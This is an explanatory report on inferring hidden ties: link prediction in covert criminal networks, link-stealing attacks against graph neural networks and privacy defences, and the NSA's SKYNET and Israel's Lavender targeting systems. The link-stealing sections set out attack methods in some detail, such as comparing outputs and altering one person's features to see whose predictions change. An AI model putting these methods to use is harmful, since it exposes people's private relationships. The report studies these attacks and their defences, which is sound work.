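Court documents supported 16 of the 17 pairs, but mostly indirectly. In one case, a suspect had told another member that the other person in the pair had been arrested, so the suspect at least knew of that person. In other cases the documents showed only that the two people had similar roles, worked in the same area or shared a close associate. Three of the 16 pairs joined one trafficker to three retailers, and the police never confirmed a direct link between the trafficker and any of them. The researchers also knew which pairs they were trying to support when they searched the documents, and they did not report the same search for random pairs of suspects. The documents are therefore good evidence that the 17 pairs were worth a second look, but weak evidence that 94% of them had real ties.

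Resource allocation, which gives even more weight than Adamic-Adar to shared contacts with few ties, did worse. Its top 17 pairs included 12 that the simple count had not selected, and the documents contained no strong evidence for any of the 12. In a trafficking ring, a shared contact with few ties may be a broker between two sides that never meet, so having such a contact in common can be a reason to doubt a tie, even though it suggests one among friends.

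### Why investigators want these tools

Berlusconi and colleagues point out that criminal procedure has many safeguards against wrong accusations but few against missing information. Suspects change phones and SIM cards, and may keep separate lines for talking to senior members. The police cannot follow everyone, so a ranked list can help them decide where to spend their time.

A detective can check 17 pairs out of 16,224 by reading the files. Requiring two shared contacts instead of three would have produced 100 pairs, and requiring four would have produced three pairs. If both people in a pair are already suspects, a wrong suggestion mostly wastes time. This is the best case for the tools, and it depends on detectives treating a score as a reason to look for evidence, not as evidence itself.

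The case is weaker for people at the edge of an investigation. One of the 17 predicted ties joined a drug dealer to the wife of a man who bought cocaine from him. The police had intercepted her calls about drug debts, so she was already a suspect. But relatives share many contacts with an offender whether or not they took part in the crime, so a score based on shared contacts will tend to pick out innocent relatives too.

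### Hidden ties are not missing at random

Most tests hide ties at random, but people in covert groups do not. Suppose that five smugglers all know one another, which makes ten ties, and that four of the ties are missing from the police record. If the four are missing at random, two people with a missing tie still have 1.25 shared contacts on average, so a score based on shared contacts can help find the tie. But if all four missing ties belong to one smuggler who never uses a phone, that smuggler has no recorded contacts in common with anyone, and every such score for that person is zero.

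*In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) describes several ways in which gaps in the record cluster. Someone who hides one relationship successfully is likely to hide others. Police with limited resources watch the people they already think are important and miss ties elsewhere. A drug courier is easier to observe than a supplier. A secretive subgroup may be missing from the record entirely.

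Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that an item is missing depends only on what the record does show. Standard network software assumes this, and Januar and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is false. They hid 35% of the pairs in the 2005 Bali network and varied whether real ties were more likely to be hidden than non-ties. The software correctly estimated how strongly the group clustered into triangles when ties and non-ties were equally likely to be hidden, but otherwise its estimate could be far too low or far too high. This matters for link prediction because the scores rely on the same clustering.

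The common shortcut of treating every missing tie as a non-tie also biased the estimates. And it made them look more certain, because it assumes that none of the missing pairs had a tie.

Boudourides tested one kind of non-random hiding, in which well-connected people lost more of their ties. A statistical model that estimates how strongly ties tend to form triangles performed well, with an AUC of 0.88 on the 2002 Bali network, compared with 0.92 under random hiding. On the 2005 Bali network, its AUC rose from 0.84 under random hiding to 0.91. But the standard deviation across trials was as high as 0.24, which is not surprising when 30% of a network's ties can be only four or five. Well-connected people also usually keep some recorded ties, unlike the smuggler without a phone.

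*Integrative Learning of Dynamically Evolving Multiplex Graphs and Nodal Attributes* (Rodriguez-Acosta, Guha and colleagues, 2026) models alliances and rivalries between 15 militant organisations, including the Taliban and Hamas, from 1998 to 2012. The model combines these ties with facts about each organisation, such as its size, ideology and leadership, because a group can hide an alliance more easily than its own growth. It recovered hidden ties with an AUC above 0.93 and predicted ties in the held-out final year with an AUC of about 0.8.

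Rodriguez-Acosta and colleagues say that militant groups conceal ties strategically, but in their test they hid ties at random. They selected each year with a 10% probability and hid each tie in a selected year with a 25% probability, so only about 2.5% of the record was missing. Alliances often last for years. For example, the Colombian groups FARC and ELN were both allies and rivals from 1999 onwards, so the model could fill in a missing 2005 from the years around it. If two groups had concealed an alliance from the start, the model would have no such years to use. Therefore 0.8 is a better guide to the model's practical value than 0.93, although it too comes from ties that outsiders eventually learned about.

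### Networks drawn up after the arrests

Researchers can test these methods only on groups that have been exposed. The data usually come from arrest warrants, trial records or police files, so investigators have already decided who belongs in the network.

Deciding whom to include in a network can remove most of the people in the original record. *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2021) describes Project Caviar, a Canadian investigation of drug importers in the 1990s. The surveillance data included 318 people, but 208 were not implicated in the trafficking. Most of the 208 had only been named in suspects' conversations, and others were relatives or legitimate businesspeople. The published network contains only the remaining 110 people, so it can't test whether a model distinguishes traffickers from people who were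 not implicated. A model that labeled everyone in the surveillance data a member would have been wrong about two in three of them.

The recorded ties also change as a case proceeds. In Operation Oversize, the network had 247 ties in the wiretap records, 189 in the arrest warrant and 113 in the judgment, which left 93 of the 182 people with no ties. The police discarded some ties with small-scale drug buyers and with people on the phone whom they never identified. A study based on the judgment would therefore describe a much sparser group than one based on the wiretaps.

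A partial record affects reported accuracy in both directions. If a model correctly predicts a tie the police never found, the test counts it as a mistake, which makes the model look worse than it is. But the ties the police did find are probably easier to predict, because they involve people the police were watching, whose other contacts are also on record. For the most careful members of a group, the second effect is probably larger, so published AUCs are likely too optimistic.

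Using the scores in an investigation could also make the record more lopsided. Police who watch the pairs that a model ranks highly will find more ties among them, partly because they are watching. If they then add those ties to the model's data, its predictions will appear to have been right.

Ficara and colleagues thought there were too few reliable and complete criminal networks to train a neural network properly. However, *Machine learning partners in criminal networks* (2022) reports "outstanding accuracy" at recovering missing partnerships in documented networks of political corruption, police intelligence and money laundering.

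### Looking for unknown members

Missing people distort the picture of a group much more than missing ties do. Ficara and colleagues randomly removed ties or people from nine criminal networks. Two of these came from an investigation of the Sicilian Mafia, one recording meetings (101 people and 256 ties) and the other phone calls (100 people and 124 ties). They then scored how similar each reduced network was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Removing 2% of the ties left the score at 0.8 or higher, but removing 2% of the people, which is two people in each Mafia network, cut it to about 0.2.

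Leaving a person out of the record also leaves out all their ties, sometimes including the only connection between two parts of a group. *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2006) gives a seven-person example in which omitting one person who belongs to two circles cuts the average number of ties per person from 3.14 to 2.33. In real investigations, the missing person may also be the most important one. Mafia bosses, for example, often avoid direct involvement in crimes to reduce their risk of arrest.

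Link prediction alone cannot find people who are missing from the record, because they score zero with everyone, as Yü, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Reconstructing Sparse Multiplex Networks with Application to Covert Networks*. Their method estimates how many ties of each type each person has, including people the police have not observed, and gives a higher probability to ties between people with many. It also combines several types of relationship, so that one can help fill gaps in another. The method can improve an estimate of the group's structure, but if someone appears in no record at all, it can only add a placeholder, and investigators would still have to identify that person.

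A more practical approach is to start from a known suspect and search outwards through a larger record, such as phone data. *The Steiner tree Prosecutor* (Troncoso and Weber, 2024) proposes a model that takes one suspect as the root and uses optimisation to build a tree of connections showing a probable version of the organisation.

Starting from a suspect helps mainly because it raises the base rate. In the city with 50 members, suppose that 20 of them are among the 2,500 people within two steps of the suspect. The model with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 18 of these members and about 25 other people, a precision of 42%, compared with under 0.5% for the whole city. But this search would miss the other 30 members, who may include everyone in the other cells if the group keeps its cells apart.

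Some covert groups have to act in public, which gives investigators another kind of evidence. In an online influence operation, one organiser may run many accounts that pose as unconnected people. The accounts can avoid following one another, but they still have to spread the same messages. Investigators can therefore build a network from these posts, for example by connecting accounts that repeatedly share the same links or text within seconds of each other. The platform has a full record of the posts, so missing data is less of a problem than in a wiretap case. It is harder to distinguish these accounts from fans and activists, who also post the same things at the same time, so a dense cluster shows that accounts are acting alike but not that one organiser controls them.

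## Does a trained graph model leak the ties it learned from?

A graph neural network (GNN) can leak ties from its training data to people who see only its predictions. Researchers call the recovery of these ties "link stealing". The platform that trained the model already has the ties, so the risk comes from people with less access, such as customers, contractors or employees in other departments.

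### Why connected people get similar outputs

A GNN mixes each person's features with those of their friends, so a tie between two people makes their results more alike. Suppose Gina and her two friends all have features (1, 0), while Hugo and his two friends all have (0, 1). If the model gives equal weight to a person's own features and their friends' average, Gina stays at (1, 0) and Hugo at (0, 1). If Gina and Hugo become friends, one round of mixing gives Gina (0.83, 0.17) and Hugo (0.17, 0.83). A second round would bring them closer still.

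The model then turns each person's list into a probability for each label, such as 80% for "genuine account" and 20% for "fake". An attacker who sees these can guess that people with similar probabilities are connected.

Similar outputs don't prove a tie, because friends tend to share traits, and shared traits alone can make outputs similar. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020), He, Jia and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by training a second model on people's features alone. If two people's outputs are much closer in the GNN than in the second model, a tie is a more likely explanation than shared traits.

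### Comparing outputs

He and colleagues assumed that the attacker can query the model but cannot see inside it. For example, a social network might hire a security company to build a fake-account detector, then send the company some of the detector's predictions for debugging. The company could use them to infer who is friends with whom.

The attacker might also have up to three other kinds of information: everyone's features, some of the true ties, and a different network to practise on. The researchers designed an attack for each of the eight possible combinations, including none of the three, and tested the attacks on eight datasets. This table shows the AUC for five of the combinations on two of the datasets, using the best practice network where one was available.

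| What the attacker has besides the outputs | Citations between papers (Citeseer) | Chemical network (ENZYMES) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| A practice network | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| Some true ties | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| Some true ties and all features | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.698 |

Knowing some of the true ties helped most. With those ties and the features, the attack's AUC was above 0.95 on seven of the eight datasets. Adding a practice network made the results worse. Two networks usually have different labels, so the attack could use only measurements that made sense in both.

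One defence is to release less of the model's output. When the model gave only its two highest probabilities for each item, the AUC of the attack that used some known ties fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS, a chemical network. This helps a little, but at an AUC of 0.855 the output still contains a lot of information about the ties.

These figures overstate the danger in practice, because the researchers tested on equal numbers of pairs with and without a tie. In one test on Citeseer, they split the pairs into two clusters by how similar the model's outputs were for the two members of each pair, and treated the closer cluster as ties. This found 99.1% of the ties with a precision of 78.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 27% of the pairs without a tie. At the same error rates, the attack would flag about 137,000 pairs in the example network of 1,000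 people and 5,000 ties, and fewer than 4% of them would have a tie.

The eight datasets also included no social network. Three were citation networks and five were chemical.

### Models that can handle new people

In the 2020 tests, the attacker only had to name a paper or molecule, and the model used all of that item's true ties to make its prediction. Many GNNs make predictions about people who were not in the training data, so whoever asks has to supply each person's features and ties. An attacker cannot supply the tie they are looking for, so any leak has to come from what the model learned in training.

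Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, tested this on six networks. One was a social network of users of the music site LastFM in Asia, with ties between people who follow each other. The researchers compared attacks that used the model's outputs with ordinary link prediction:

| Information used on the LastFM network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Features | 0.798 |
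| Features and surrounding ties | 0.866 |
| Model outputs, with no ties supplied | 0.850 |
| Model outputs and features | 0.883 |
| Model outputs, features and surrounding ties | 0.930 |

The rise from 0.866 to 0.930 is the best measure of what the model adds, since an attacker with the features and surrounding ties could reach 0.866 without it. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an attacker finding 80% of the ties would wrongly flag about 23% of the pairs without ties if they lacked the model's outputs, and about 11% if they had them. But only about one pair in 900 on LastFM has a tie, so the share of flagged pairs that have ties would rise from about 0.4% to about 0.8%.

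The attacker in this study also had good practice data. The researchers split each network in half, trained the target model on part of one half, and gave the attacker the other. They report that practice data of a different size or kind reduced the attack's success only slightly.

A model's outputs are a poor clue to ties between people it puts in different categories. For example, a model that predicts gender gives men and women very different outputs, although men and women often follow each other. In *LinkThief*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such ties by combining the outputs with the pattern of known ties around each pair. Their attacker needs part of the true network, perhaps from an earlier leak, and a practice network. Their example is a system that recommends doctors, where a tie between a patient and a heart specialist suggests that the patient has heart disease.

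Large language models can also carry out the attack. In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one to answer whether two items were linked, given a text description of each and the GNN's probabilities for them. Earlier attack models took a fixed number of probabilities as input, so an attacker needed a new model for each set of labels. A single language model could handle several datasets, and it improved on the earlier attacks. Some of that improvement may not come from leakage, because two papers with similar abstracts are more likely to cite each other whatever the GNN learned.

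### Changing one person's data and watching another's output

An attacker who can change the model's inputs has a much better clue to ties than similarity. A GNN passes features along ties, so changing one person's features also changes the predictions for their friends.

The attack in *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) is based on a real case at an international internet company. One division had data on users' behaviour. Another had the ties between users, but privacy rules prevented it from sharing them. The second division could instead train a GNN on both kinds of data and let the first query it. Someone in the first division could then change one user's features, query the model again and measure how much everyone else's predictions moved. The attack ranks all pairs by this influence and guesses that the top-ranked pairs have ties. It recovered many ties across 11 datasets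 without any known ties or practice network.

*GRID* (2025) describes another version, in which the attacker adds a fake account to the network and connects it to one target. A typical GNN has two layers and passes features at most two steps, so the fake account's features can reach only the target and the target's friends. Anyone other than the target whose prediction changes when those features change must be a friend of the target.

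Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, used these methods to reconstruct whole sections of a network, which they call a topology attack. They took five connected sections of 100 nodes from each network and told the attacker how many ties each section had. The attacker then chose that many of the 4,950 possible pairs. They scored the guess by overlap, the number of ties in both the guess and the true network divided by the number in either.

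The attack that used influence recovered every tie with no mistakes on all three networks in the main results, an overlap of 100%. Comparing outputs gave an overlap between 17% and 28%. Because the attacker guesses as many ties as there are, an overlap of 28% means that about 44% of the guessed ties were real.

Removing a tie from a trained model may not undo the leak. Companies can use "unlearning" to remove the influence of some data without retraining the model, for example when a user asks for deletion. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that nobody can recover the deleted ties. It presents an attack that tries to reconstruct them from partial knowledge of the network and the updated model's outputs.

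### Are the tests realistic?

The attacks based on influence are the most powerful, but they require the most access. The attacker must either add accounts or query the model repeatedly about the same people with altered data, and the model's owner must use the complete set of ties to answer every query. Two divisions of one company might work this way. A public service could limit the number of queries or return only labels, although Wu and colleagues found that their attacks usually still worked with labels alone.

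Knowing the number of ties is also a larger advantage than it seems. Fu and colleagues argue that public statistics often include the number of ties on a major platform, but these platform-wide totals would not tell an attacker how many ties there are among 100 particular people. The researchers in these studies also trained the target models themselves, so the results show what is possible, not how often it happens.

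However, average results can hide a serious risk to a few people. Suppose an attack finds only 1% of ties but is right about 90% of those it flags. Its AUC could be unimpressive, but the people it identifies would still lose their privacy. Agbaje and Olufowobi make this argument in *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks* (2026). They tested attackers who were allowed very few mistakes and found that the risk remained significant even when the attackers saw only the model's outputs.

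Some ties are much easier to steal than others. In *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a difference in AUC of about 25% between groups of ties in a credit dataset. Zhong, Yu and colleagues also studied these differences in *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*. One likely reason for them is that when a model averages the features of a person's friends, each friend counts for half of the average if the person has two friends, but only 1% if the person has 100. The ties of people with few friends may therefore be the easiest to expose through influence.

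### Was a person in the training data?

The fact that a model was trained on someone's data can also be sensitive. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a social network that trains a classifier on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable, to offer them mental-health support. Anyone who learned that a user was in the training data would learn that the platform considered the user vulnerable.

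The way researchers choose the training data can reveal who is in it. In snowball sampling, which contact tracers use, researchers start with a few people and repeatedly add some of each person's friends. Suppose everyone has ten friends and the researchers add three of each person's friends at random. If they have done this for five of someone's friends, the chance that this person is in the sample is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An attacker who knows the network and the sampling method can work this out before querying the model.

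*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) also tested the common rule of thumb that a model leaks little about membership if it performs about as well on new people as on its training data. The rule was unreliable for GNNs. Letting the model use ties between the training data and new people narrowed the performance gap, but the attacker's success sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

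### Differential privacy for one tie

The main defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that one record can have only a limited effect on what is released. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two networks G and G′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs:

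Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(G′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. The networks being compared differ in one tie under **edge-level** privacy, and in one person and all of that person's ties under **node-level** privacy.

When δ is 0, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds that a particular tie exists by at most e^ε, if nothing else in the data bears on that tie. This factor is 2.7 when ε = 1, 7.4 when ε = 2 and about 1,100 when ε = 7, so a model can be "differentially private" and still give very little protection.

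The simplest way to protect every tie is to flip records at random. For each pair of nodes, the owner changes a tie to a non-tie, or a non-tie to a tie, with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 2 this probability is 11.9%, so a connected pair has an 88.1% chance of appearing tied in the released network and an unconnected pair has an 11.9% chance, a ratio of e².

The example network has 5,000 ties and 494,500 pairs without one. Flipping has the following effect:

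| ε | Chance of flipping | Real ties kept | False ties added | Share of released ties that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 3,655 | 133,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 4,404 | 58,900 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4,910 | 8,900 | 36% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 4,995 | 450 | 92% |

At ε = 2, the released network keeps about 4,400 real ties and adds about 59,000 false ones, leaving a typical person with about nine real friends and 118 false ones. Only 7% of the released ties are real, which protects each tie well but makes the network almost useless for training. At ε = 7, the network is nearly the same as the original, so it is useful for training but also useful to an attacker.

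### Adding noise during training

A better approach is to leave the ties unchanged and add noise to the totals that the GNN computes from them. *PriDyG* (2026) explains why this needs relatively little noise. If no person's features can exceed a fixed size, adding or removing a tie changes the totals of only the two people it joins, and each by a limited amount. Any later calculation that uses only the noisy totals does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

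Suppose each person in the example network has one feature, which is +1 if they support a policy and −1 if they oppose it, and that opinion in the network is evenly split. Someone with eight friends in favour and two against has friends whose features total 6. One tie can change two people's totals by at most 1 each, so at ε = 2 the owner can add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each total. The released figure is roughly 6 ± 1.4, which still clearly shows that most of the friends are supporters.

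With flipped records, the same person's total would average about 5.3, but the 118 false friends would add noise with a standard deviation of about 11, so the total would carry almost no information about the real friends. Flipping creates this extra noise because it has to hide each of the 989 possible ties to strangers separately. Adding noise to the total instead avoids this.

The advantage is smaller in practice. Real models have hundreds of features that each need noise, and every additional round of mixing uses some of the privacy allowance.

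Fu and colleagues compared six defences at ε = 7. The table shows the results on their LastFM network, where the model predicted a label for each user. The overlap is for whichever of their three attacks did best.

| Defence | Where the noise goes | Overlap between guessed and true ties | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 100% | 82% |
| EdgeRand | Record of each pair, by flipping | 99% | 70% |
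| LapEdge | Record of each pair, by adding random numbers | 58% | 55% |
| LPGNet | Counts of each person's ties to clusters | 23% | 57% |
| Eclipse | Compressed version of the network | 21% | 74% |
| PrivGraph | Ties within and between communities | 19% | 47% |
| GAP | Totals over each person's friends | 17% | 68% |

GAP leaked the least, with nearly the same accuracy as EdgeRand, which hid almost nothing. Eclipse lost the least accuracy and reduced the overlap to 21%.

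A private GNN is worth using only if it is more accurate than a model that ignores ties and therefore leaks none. In tests by Wu and colleagues on LastFM, such a model was right 72% of the time. Only Eclipse clearly beats that model, though the comparison is rough because the two studies divided their data differently.

Fu and colleagues conclude that edge-level privacy is an inadequate defence. Their evidence is strong for ε = 7, which they chose as the best balance between privacy and accuracy, but weaker for smaller values. *LinkTeller* also found that defences sometimes failed when ε was above 5. Some of the overlap that remains under the best defences may not be leakage, because people with similar features are more likely to be friends and an attacker can exploit that without access to any ties.

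Fu and colleagues instead propose training on an invented network that contains none of the real ties. Their method, PGR, starts with no ties and adds one at a time, each time choosing the false tie that best helps the new model match the original model's predictions. It greatly reduced leakage, and accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. An attacker who knows how PGR works also knows that every tie in the invented network is false in reality, although this knowledge helped little in the tests. A version that adds edge-level privacy has a guarantee, but for some defences it can no longer ensure that the invented network avoids every real tie.

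### Protecting a whole person

Edge-level privacy at ε = 2 limits what an attacker can learn about one tie, but the protection weakens quickly for several ties together. Changing one tie can change the probability of any given output by a factor of up to e², so changing ten can change it by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Hiding a person's whole social circle, or whether they were in the data at all, requires node-level privacy.

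This is much harder to achieve. In the example network, a single account connected to everyone would add 1,000 ties to the existing 5,000, and the noise has to hide a change of that size. The usual solution is to cap the number of ties per person, but adding one person can change which of other people's ties the cap removes. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections*, a November 2026 paper, gives a way of applying the cap that keeps this effect as small as possible, and applies it to training on data such as email threads and text messages.

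The noise can also distort the network itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for releasing private networks, describes one called PrivCom that keeps the same list of people and has to add many false ties to make everyone hard to tell apart. Ke and colleagues instead add the noise during training and limit how far information about each person can travel along ties. They report that their method resists link stealing better than earlier ones on networks of friends and enemies.

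### What differential privacy does not hide

Edge-level privacy does not hide membership in a close-knit group, because many weak clues together can identify a member. Suppose that 20 people in the example network all know one another, and that the owner releases the network after flipping records at ε = 2. Only 7% of the released ties are real, but a member of the group will appear to have ties to about 17 of the other 19 members, compared with about two for an outsider. Someone who knew 19 of the members could search for anyone with released ties to at least ten of them. This would almost always identify the twentieth member, and would flag a non-member in only about one in 30 searches.

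Differential privacy also conflicts with some uses of the data. *EdgeRefine*, a July 2026 paper on a more accurate way to randomly change ties, acknowledges that link prediction is fundamentally at odds with hiding ties. A very accurate friend suggestion reveals a tie even if that tie was never in the training data.

The guarantee also covers only the outputs of the protected model. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) points out that ties can leak through people's features, their labels and the model's internal lists as well as its predictions. A company that adds noise to the predictions but shares the internal lists unprotected may still expose the ties.

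Differential privacy does not prevent people from inferring a trait from general patterns. The MIT students' model of sexual orientation consisted of little more than two numbers, which describe how the chance that a man is gay rises with the share of his friends who are openly gay. The students could have computed these numbers with differential privacy, and with enough men in the data the results would have been almost the same. Nobody could then have used the numbers to work out whether a particular man was in the data. But anyone who could see a man's friend list could still have used them to estimate the chance that he was gay, even if he had never been in the study.

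## What has happened when governments picked people out by their connections?

Intelligence agencies, armies and police forces have used models like these to decide whom to watch, arrest or kill. Connections were usually one kind of evidence among several. In the best-documented case, the US National Security Agency's search for al-Qaeda couriers, the analysts chose not to trace whom the known couriers had called.

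### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of top-secret slides that Edward Snowden later leaked. The analysts believed that seven phones belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. To find other people who used their phones in similar ways, they searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left that country or Afghanistan.

They described each phone by 80 measures of its calls and travel, such as how many calls it received a day and how many mobile cells it had connected to. To test a model, they set aside each of the seven phones in turn, trained the model to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the one they had set aside. They then worked out what share of 100,000 random phones the model would also flag if they set its threshold to catch half of the couriers, assuming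 that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

Their first model averaged the known couriers' measurements and looked for phones close to the average. A random forest, the kind of model the Friendster researchers used, did far better. They improved it further by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and adding to the training data the mobile numbers in those reports that had "interesting" travel patterns.

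| Model | False alarm rate when it misses half the couriers | Wrong flags among 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

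Some press reports attach the 99,000 to the 0.008% rate, but it belongs to the earlier model.

The analysts did not estimate how many al-Qaeda couriers there were. If there were 100, each random forest would find 50 of them, but only about 0.05% of the people the first flagged and about 1.1% of the people the second flagged would be couriers.

The error rates are uncertain because the test had only seven couriers. A model that could find just a quarter of all couriers would still find at least three of the seven about one time in four. The seven may also have been unusually easy to recognise, since the agency had already found them. Another problem is that a number could enter the extra training data because it appeared in a report about couriers and its owner travelled a lot, without anyone having confirmed that the owner was a courier. Adding these numbers cut the false alarm rate by a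 factor of more than 20, but the mean reciprocal rank of the known couriers fell slightly, from about 1/10 to 1/14.

Analysts would probably look only at the top of the ranking, where precision should be higher. They were encouraged that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones, about 33 times as many as expected by chance. But the agency monitored phones for many reasons. The 0.64 phones expected by chance in 500 imply that it was monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million, and few of those can have been couriers' phones. Numbers in intelligence reports are also likely to be monitored, so if the analysts left the numbers they had trained on in the ranking, some of the 21 could be phones that the model had already learned to recognise.

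The analysts wrote that they had not used "call chaining", which means tracing calls from a known number to other numbers, then to the numbers those called, so SKYNET did not infer membership from ties to known members. The Intercept, the news site that published the slides, found that the analysts also described measuring each phone's "social network", and that a second presentation from 2012 suggested asking whom a traveller calls on arrival. The scores may therefore have included some facts about a person's contacts, but the model mainly searched for people who behaved like couriers, regardless of whom they knew.

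Following a known person's calls starts from a much higher base rate. According to The Intercept, the CIA used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier and find Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan. This is the strongest example in favour of using phone metadata, but it involved following one suspect, so it is little evidence of how well a search of 55 million phones would work.

### The journalist at the top of the list

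The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts presented him as an example of what SKYNET could do. On their slide, they labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career and had interviewed bin Laden several times. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another at his office. A reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda leaders and brings back their messages may well produce phone records like a courier's. The model could have been right about Zaidan's movements even if he did not belong to al-Qaeda.

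SKYNET did not create the accusation, though. The slide gave Zaidan's terrorist watch list number, so the government evidently had a file on him already. The slides include no evidence for the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it. Letters found in bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda saw Zaidan as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with. In one, bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and asked that he not interview bin Laden's family.

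In this case, the same meetings with al-Qaeda leaders may have produced both the file and the phone records. If so, a high score for someone already on a watch list would have added little evidence of membership, though it could look like independent confirmation.

The slides don't describe a strike, and the NSA declined to answer questions about how it used the people SKYNET identified. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not referring to this program. The 99,000 and 4,400 are therefore estimates of how many people the models would wrongly flag, not how many were harmed.

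### Lavender

Much more has been reported about how the Israeli army used the Lavender system in Gaza than about how the system works. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war that began in October 2023. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants for possible air strikes, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

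*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about the pair's research paper on Lavender, describes how the system reportedly works. Lavender combines phone locations, communications, payments, video surveillance and other records with information about family relations and social structures. It learns from a small number of confirmed militants, then scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble those militants. The army chooses a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.

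Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rehak, a computer scientist, call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the model has confirmed examples of militants but none of civilians. SKYNET's developers had the same problem and assumed that randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people.

Ties seem to have mattered more in Lavender than in SKYNET. According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote a 2021 book about building such a "target machine". The book said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, could raise a person's score. But such a group may also include relatives and neighbours. Nobody outside the army has published the weights Lavender gives to ties, so it is impossible to say how many of the 37,000 it would have marked without them.

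The officers described very light checks. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp".

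According to the investigation, the army gave sweeping approval to use the lists after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that held for everyone on the lists, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed in error. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so the false alarm rate would be around 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% for SKYNET's first random forest.

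| | SKYNET, known couriers | SKYNET, extra numbers | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones or people scored | 55 million | 55 million | 2.3 million |
| False alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.008% | about 0.16% |
| Wrong flags | 99,000 | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| Precision | 0.05%, if there were 100 couriers | 1.1%, if there were 100 couriers | 90% |

The precision differs so much because the base rates do, meaning the share of each population that belonged to the group being sought. If 33,300 of Lavender's flags were right, at least one person in 70 in Gaza belonged to the groups the army was looking for, whereas 100 couriers among 55 million phones would be one in 550,000.

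A precision of 90% is still a weak justification for an air strike. The army's check presumably compared the flags with its own intelligence, which could be wrong in the same way as the model. Abraham's sources also said the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. How many of these count as errors depends on how the army defines membership. The 10% error rate covers only mistakes about the intended target. The army often bombed people at home at night, when their families were there, so a strike on a correctly flagged person could also kill relatives and neighbours.

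In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the army's rules and international law. The six officers' accounts contradict this and are detailed and broadly consistent, but the officers were anonymous, and the army has not released the records that would settle the matter.

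Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the system leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Their technical description draws partly on the earlier reporting, including Abraham's, so it does not independently confirm what the officers said. But the design they describe would be a problem even if the scores were accurate, because a commander who needs more targets can get them by lowering the threshold, without any new evidence about anyone.

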